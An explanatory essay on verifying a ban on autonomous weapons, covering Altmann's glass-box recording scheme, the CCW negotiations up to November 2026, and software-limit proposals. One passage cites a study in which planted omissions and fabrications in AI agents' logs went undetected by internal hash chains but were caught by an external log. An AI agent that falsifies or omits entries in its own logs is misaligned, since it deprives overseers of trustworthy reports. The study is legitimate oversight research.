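The organisation could check strikes at random or investigate suspicious ones, for example if a weapon seemed to react faster than a human could. A drone that destroys itself in the attack would send its data to the console beforehand. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks.

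### What the records could prove

A matching hash is good evidence that the army has not edited a record, but it does not show that the army recorded every attack. Altmann suggested in 2024 that hashes could ensure that the information is complete as well as correct. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves more generally that if someone leaves a forbidden action out of a log, the remaining entries still pass every check. The paper also cites an experiment on software that runs AI agents, with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A chain of hashes over the software's own log exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28.

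The glass box on the weapon partly solves this problem, because it can detect a launch even if the console has no record of an order. But only weapons registered with the treaty organisation have a glass box, and an army could hide others.

It could also stage the records. Software could choose the target and make the console send an order just before the launch, while a soldier pretends to operate the console on camera. The recorded times would be in the right order and the hashes would match. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They suggest making the weapon work only with physical keys, which the operator and the commander would have to guard personally.

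A more common problem may be an operator who does give the order but approves whatever the computer suggests. Gubrud and Altmann want the commander to have enough information to distinguish soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire otherwise. The records would help enforce this, since an investigator could see what was on the screen and how long the operator took. But the standard would rule out any attack in which the commander depends on AI to recognise the target, and many armies might refuse to accept that.

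### Is a late check good enough?

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, concluded in 2021 that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable" and recommended research into how to verify future agreements. Altmann agrees that inspectors can hardly confirm in advance that a weapon cannot attack autonomously. Unlike the Commission, he thinks a check after the attack can provide enough certainty.

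*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) quotes a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, that inspectors should detect a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the violator its benefit. The glass boxes would fail this test in a short war, because a country could prepare an autonomous mode in secret, use it in a surprise attack and win before the treaty organisation asked for any records. In a longer war, the risk of exposure might still deter a government.

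Gubrud and Altmann considered their measures sufficient for autonomous weapons aimed at people and at targets without strategic importance. They thought states might need stronger measures against strategic threats, though they expected large test programmes to be hard to keep secret. The scheme is therefore much better at enforcing the law of war than at preventing the sudden escalation that the stability argument is about.

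Mittelsteadt proposes a way to check weapons before they attack. Inspectors would examine only the parts that control the use of force and trace where those parts get their commands. The rest of the software could stay secret, but if a firing command could come from the secret part, inspectors would have to assume that AI might send it. Hashes of the approved code would help them notice later changes. This method is less intrusive than inspecting all the software, but armies would still have to let inspectors examine one of the most sensitive parts of a weapon.

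Investigators can also look for evidence that the army does not control. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests measuring how fast weapons react, watching how large swarms adapt to events, and examining crashed drones. A drone with no means of receiving commands was probably autonomous, while one without a specialised AI chip probably was not. Such evidence could reveal attacks missing from the official records. But a large group of drones may only be following a programmed route, and military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

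States could also agree on a ban without formal compliance checks. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, which have no such checks. The Alva Myrdal Centre studied 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that about 40 per cent of the regulated weapons had no oversight. But a weapon that reacts faster than the enemy's would be much more tempting to keep than a blinding laser.

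The glass boxes were still a concept in 2024, eleven years after Gubrud and Altmann first described them. Altmann called on computer scientists and engineers to develop and test them, and to study systematically how a country might cheat.

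## What states and later AI arms control proposals took up

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with 128 parties. Its limits are in five protocols, which cover mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, explosives left behind after a war, and weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

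Altmann saw the blinding-laser protocol as a model because the United States and other military powers had given up a weapon before deploying it. *Preventive regulation of autonomous weapon systems* (Dahlmann and Dickow, 2019), a study for a Berlin research institute that advises the German government and parliament, notes that the protocol is also the CCW's only preventive ban. Most of the other protocols restrict how armies use weapons they already have.

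The ban on blinding lasers is hard to repeat for autonomous weapons, because armed forces stand to gain much more from autonomy than they did from the lasers. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, lists faster reactions, the ability of one soldier to supervise dozens of weapons, and the absence of a radio link that the enemy could jam.

### Talks since 2014

The CCW parties held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and set up a group of government experts in 2017. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The German government called the principles an important milestone, while campaigners found them vague or redundant.

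The talks concentrated on the law of war. Dahlmann and Dickow noted in 2019 that the experts had hardly discussed arms races or accidental escalation, the dangers central to Altmann's stability argument.

In 2023 the parties asked the experts to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair turned these into a draft that the group revised from 2024 on. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots.

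The next decision was due at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the responsible committee, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries had voted in late October for a UN resolution on the subject.

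### The Review Conference of November 2026

A clear majority supported a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The parties did not adopt it. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the week:

| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with every operative part in brackets and weaker alternatives beside it |
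| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an "instrument" that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia had blocked the agenda on the first day, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. According to the legal news service Jurist, Russia argued that the existing law of war governs autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms to binding prohibitions.

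The experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and they will again need consensus.

The title of the campaign's own count, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, slightly overstates the support. According to Jurist, some of the 98 states are only open to negotiating binding rules. Still, the 98 make up about half the world's countries.

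Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" and argued that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) includes the Swiss statement and a news report in which campaigners call the result the lowest common denominator.

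The Swiss have a point, since the experts previously had to produce only elements of an instrument and must now produce the instrument itself. But whether it will be legally binding is still undecided, as it was in 2023.

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did when its members failed to agree on banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty might discourage others from using autonomous weapons against people, but it would bind only the states that joined. It would therefore do little about the danger Altmann worries about most, a clash between the autonomous forces of major powers.

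### Would a ban still be preventive?

The answer depends on which task the machine performs. Sauer divides an attack into finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it, engaging it and assessing the damage. The debate is mainly about selecting and engaging.

Cruise missiles and long-range drones have navigated automatically for decades. In Ukraine, where both sides jam satellite signals, some drones now navigate by comparing camera images with stored maps.

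Automatic tracking is also used in combat. The operator of a small attack drone marks a vehicle on the screen, and software tracks it and steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, even if jamming has cut the radio link. A human still chooses the target, but nobody can call off the attack once the link is gone.

Target selection without a human is much rarer. Defensive systems such as Phalanx and Patriot can do it against incoming missiles. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area and attacks radars when it detects their signals. Sauer considers it an autonomous weapon. That is hard to reconcile with Altmann's 2024 statement that weapons searching an area for targets did not exist, apart from possible early models.

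There is less evidence of drones that select vehicles or people. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets using onboard AI. The report is one side's account of an enemy weapon, and it does not show how often the drone attacks without an operator's approval. After the Geneva conference, the director of Stop Killer Robots said that armies were deploying autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle". That phrase could also describe software that suggests targets to a human.

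Few people are asking for a ban on automatic navigation or tracking, which would come too late. A ban on machines that select people and vehicles could still come before such machines are widely used, though probably not before they are first used. The time left may be short, because a drone that can track a vehicle already has the camera and computer it would need to choose one. Dahlmann and Dickow discuss exempting weapons that armies used before a certain date, but note that it is unclear whether these weapons could then receive software updates.

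### When states agree to hold back

In 2015, Dickow and colleagues used two simple game theory models to explore why states had limited missile defence but not cyberweapons or military robots. In each model, governments A and B can either arm or hold back, and each ranks the outcomes from 3 (best) to 0 (worst).

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
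| Both arm | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| A arms, B holds back | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, both governments would rather hold back together than race, but each fears that the other will cheat. They can solve this if each holds back for as long as the other does. New weapons usually take years to develop, so a government that discovers cheating has time to respond. In a deadlock, both governments prefer to race, so a treaty would achieve nothing.

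Dickow and colleagues think the superpowers were in a deadlock over missile defence until the mid-1960s, when scientists' arguments against it persuaded the US government and, through contacts with Soviet colleagues, the Soviet government too. They think this turned the deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma.

Negotiators still had to define what they were banning. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty covered missiles and radars only if a country had built, deployed or tested them for missile defence, so space research could continue. The United States was also ahead in missile defence technology and had more to give up, but the companion limits on long-range missiles made up for this because the Soviet Union was building new heavy ones.

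Cyberweapons are much harder to control. Attackers and defenders both need to know about flaws in the target's software. Victims often cannot prove who attacked them, so they cannot respond in kind when a state cheats. Dickow and colleagues therefore recommend rules on behaviour, such as a taboo on attacking power grids, instead of limits on technology.

They were more hopeful about robots, where they thought states could solve the problems of definition and verification. The main obstacle was that the leading powers saw the military benefits and paid too little attention to the dangers. They also expected an agreement to become easier as China caught up with the United States, because both would then give up similar advantages.

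The American and Russian positions in 2026 suggest that this was too optimistic, but they do not prove a deadlock, because a government that would like mutual restraint but expects others to cheat might also refuse a treaty. Better verification could change that government's mind, but it would make no difference in a deadlock. The analysis also relies on weapons taking a long time to develop. If a country can make its drones autonomous with a software update, its rivals may have very little time to respond.

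Some arms control researchers conclude that campaigners must first challenge the military advantages that governments expect. Arguments about law and human dignity have won over many states, but not those with the most advanced weapons. These states might listen to a warning that rivals will copy their weapons and that wars could become too fast for anyone to control. The researchers accept that campaigners would then have to take military needs seriously and perhaps settle for restrictions, such as allowing autonomous weapons only in a defined area or against other uncrewed weapons.

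Sauer agrees that the strategic dangers should worry the great powers, but expects moral arguments to create more public pressure. He cites a 2018 survey for the campaign in which 61 per cent of respondents worldwide opposed autonomous weapons, including 52 per cent in the United States and 60 per cent in Russia. Dahlmann and Dickow are wary of such polls because the questions are often leading. The US and Russian governments still resisted a treaty in 2026 despite the reported opposition.

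### The case against a special ban

Some governments doubt that autonomous weapons need a treaty of their own. Using a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers is already unlawful where both are present. Altmann conceded that the legal argument for a treaty fails if a weapon can tell them apart. The United States has argued that autonomy could help soldiers comply with the law. Supporters of this view point out that a machine does not panic or seek revenge, and can hold its fire because it has no life to protect.

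Another argument is that technology changes faster than treaties, so a ban that named particular AI methods could soon be out of date, while general rules on the use of force would still apply. Dahlmann and Dickow partly agree. They warn that a ban on development could hinder civilian robotics, and they think restricting use is more practical.

These are good reasons not to ban particular AI methods, but they are less convincing against a rule that a human must decide on each attack. Such a rule also governs use, and it applies whether the software is a modern neural network or a defensive gun's decades-old program. Existing law regulates how an army conducts its attacks, but it does not stop two armies from deploying forces that could start a war by accident. A rule on use alone would also leave development and testing unrestricted, which Altmann wanted to avoid.

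### Limiting software

Altmann's method is difficult to apply to AI mainly because software has no visible size or shape for an inspector to measure. Sauer writes that almost any weapon can have autonomous functions, and that the parts may be far apart, with a camera on one drone, the software in a command post and the missile on another aircraft. Inspectors counted weapons under the CFE Treaty, but counting does not help if they cannot tell which weapons are autonomous.

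Later proposals therefore limit other things. The table compares three of them and shows what they owe to Altmann.

| Proposal | What it limits, and when | How to check it | Link to Altmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickow and colleagues, 2015 | Weapons that combine too many dangerous capabilities; meanwhile, a mutual halt to deployment and use | Inspections that vary with the weapon's armament and autonomy | Cites his work on preventive arms control and the "glass box" |
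| Dahlmann and Dickow, 2019 | Selecting and attacking targets without human control, mainly at the stage of use | No worked-out method; they expect checking to be a problem | Cites Altmann and Sauer on escalation |
| Sauer, 2021 | The same, through standards for both design and use | Shared case studies and standards, but no inspections | Credits Altmann's 2004 article with first describing the pressure for fast attack |

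The borrowing from Altmann is clearest for the stability argument and for verification. The demand for "meaningful human control" has a different origin, since Sauer traces the phrase to Article 36, a British organisation. In 2005 Altmann had suggested, as a fallback, requiring a human decision, but there is no documented link between his proposal and the wording that states now discuss. None of the three proposals uses his ten criteria.

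A rule on human control limits conduct, and what it requires depends on the situation. Sauer thinks a frigate on the open sea could let its guns fire automatically at incoming missiles for a short time and still be under human control. In a city, a soldier in a tank would have to trigger every shell and have enough information to judge the target. Software that assists the soldier makes the rule harder to enforce. Dahlmann and Dickow warn that if a program filters the data and offers a few options, the person who presses the button may not understand how the program arrived at them.

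The thresholds that Dickow and colleagues suggest are closer to Altmann's visible limits. States would score a weapon's armament, sensors, autonomous functions and human controls, and ban it if the total was too high. Inspectors could examine the guns and sensors, but Dickow and colleagues concede that this would not fully solve the problem of checking software. A small drone with one explosive charge might also stay below the threshold, even though thousands of them could be very dangerous.

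Another possible limit is on the speed of weapons. Some researchers suggest slowing them down to give leaders more time to think, as storing nuclear warheads away from their missiles does. This would address the stability problem directly. It would also cover soldiers with implants that speed up their reactions, who might make a crisis more dangerous even with a human in control. The researchers call Gubrud and Altmann's glass boxes a promising start on verification.

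Dahlmann and Dickow also suggest starting with the data that developers use to train military AI. In 2019 such data was scarce, because the internet had plenty of civilian pictures but few useful examples from combat. The war in Ukraine has since produced an enormous amount of drone footage. Data is also as easy to copy and hide as software, so inspectors would face much the same problem.

Recording each attack makes it unnecessary to inspect the software, but the means of recording have to be built into weapons and consoles before a war starts. States would therefore have to agree on technical standards as well as a rule for Altmann's verification scheme to work. The CCW experts could work on such standards in 2027 and 2028, but it is still undecided whether their instrument will include any verification.
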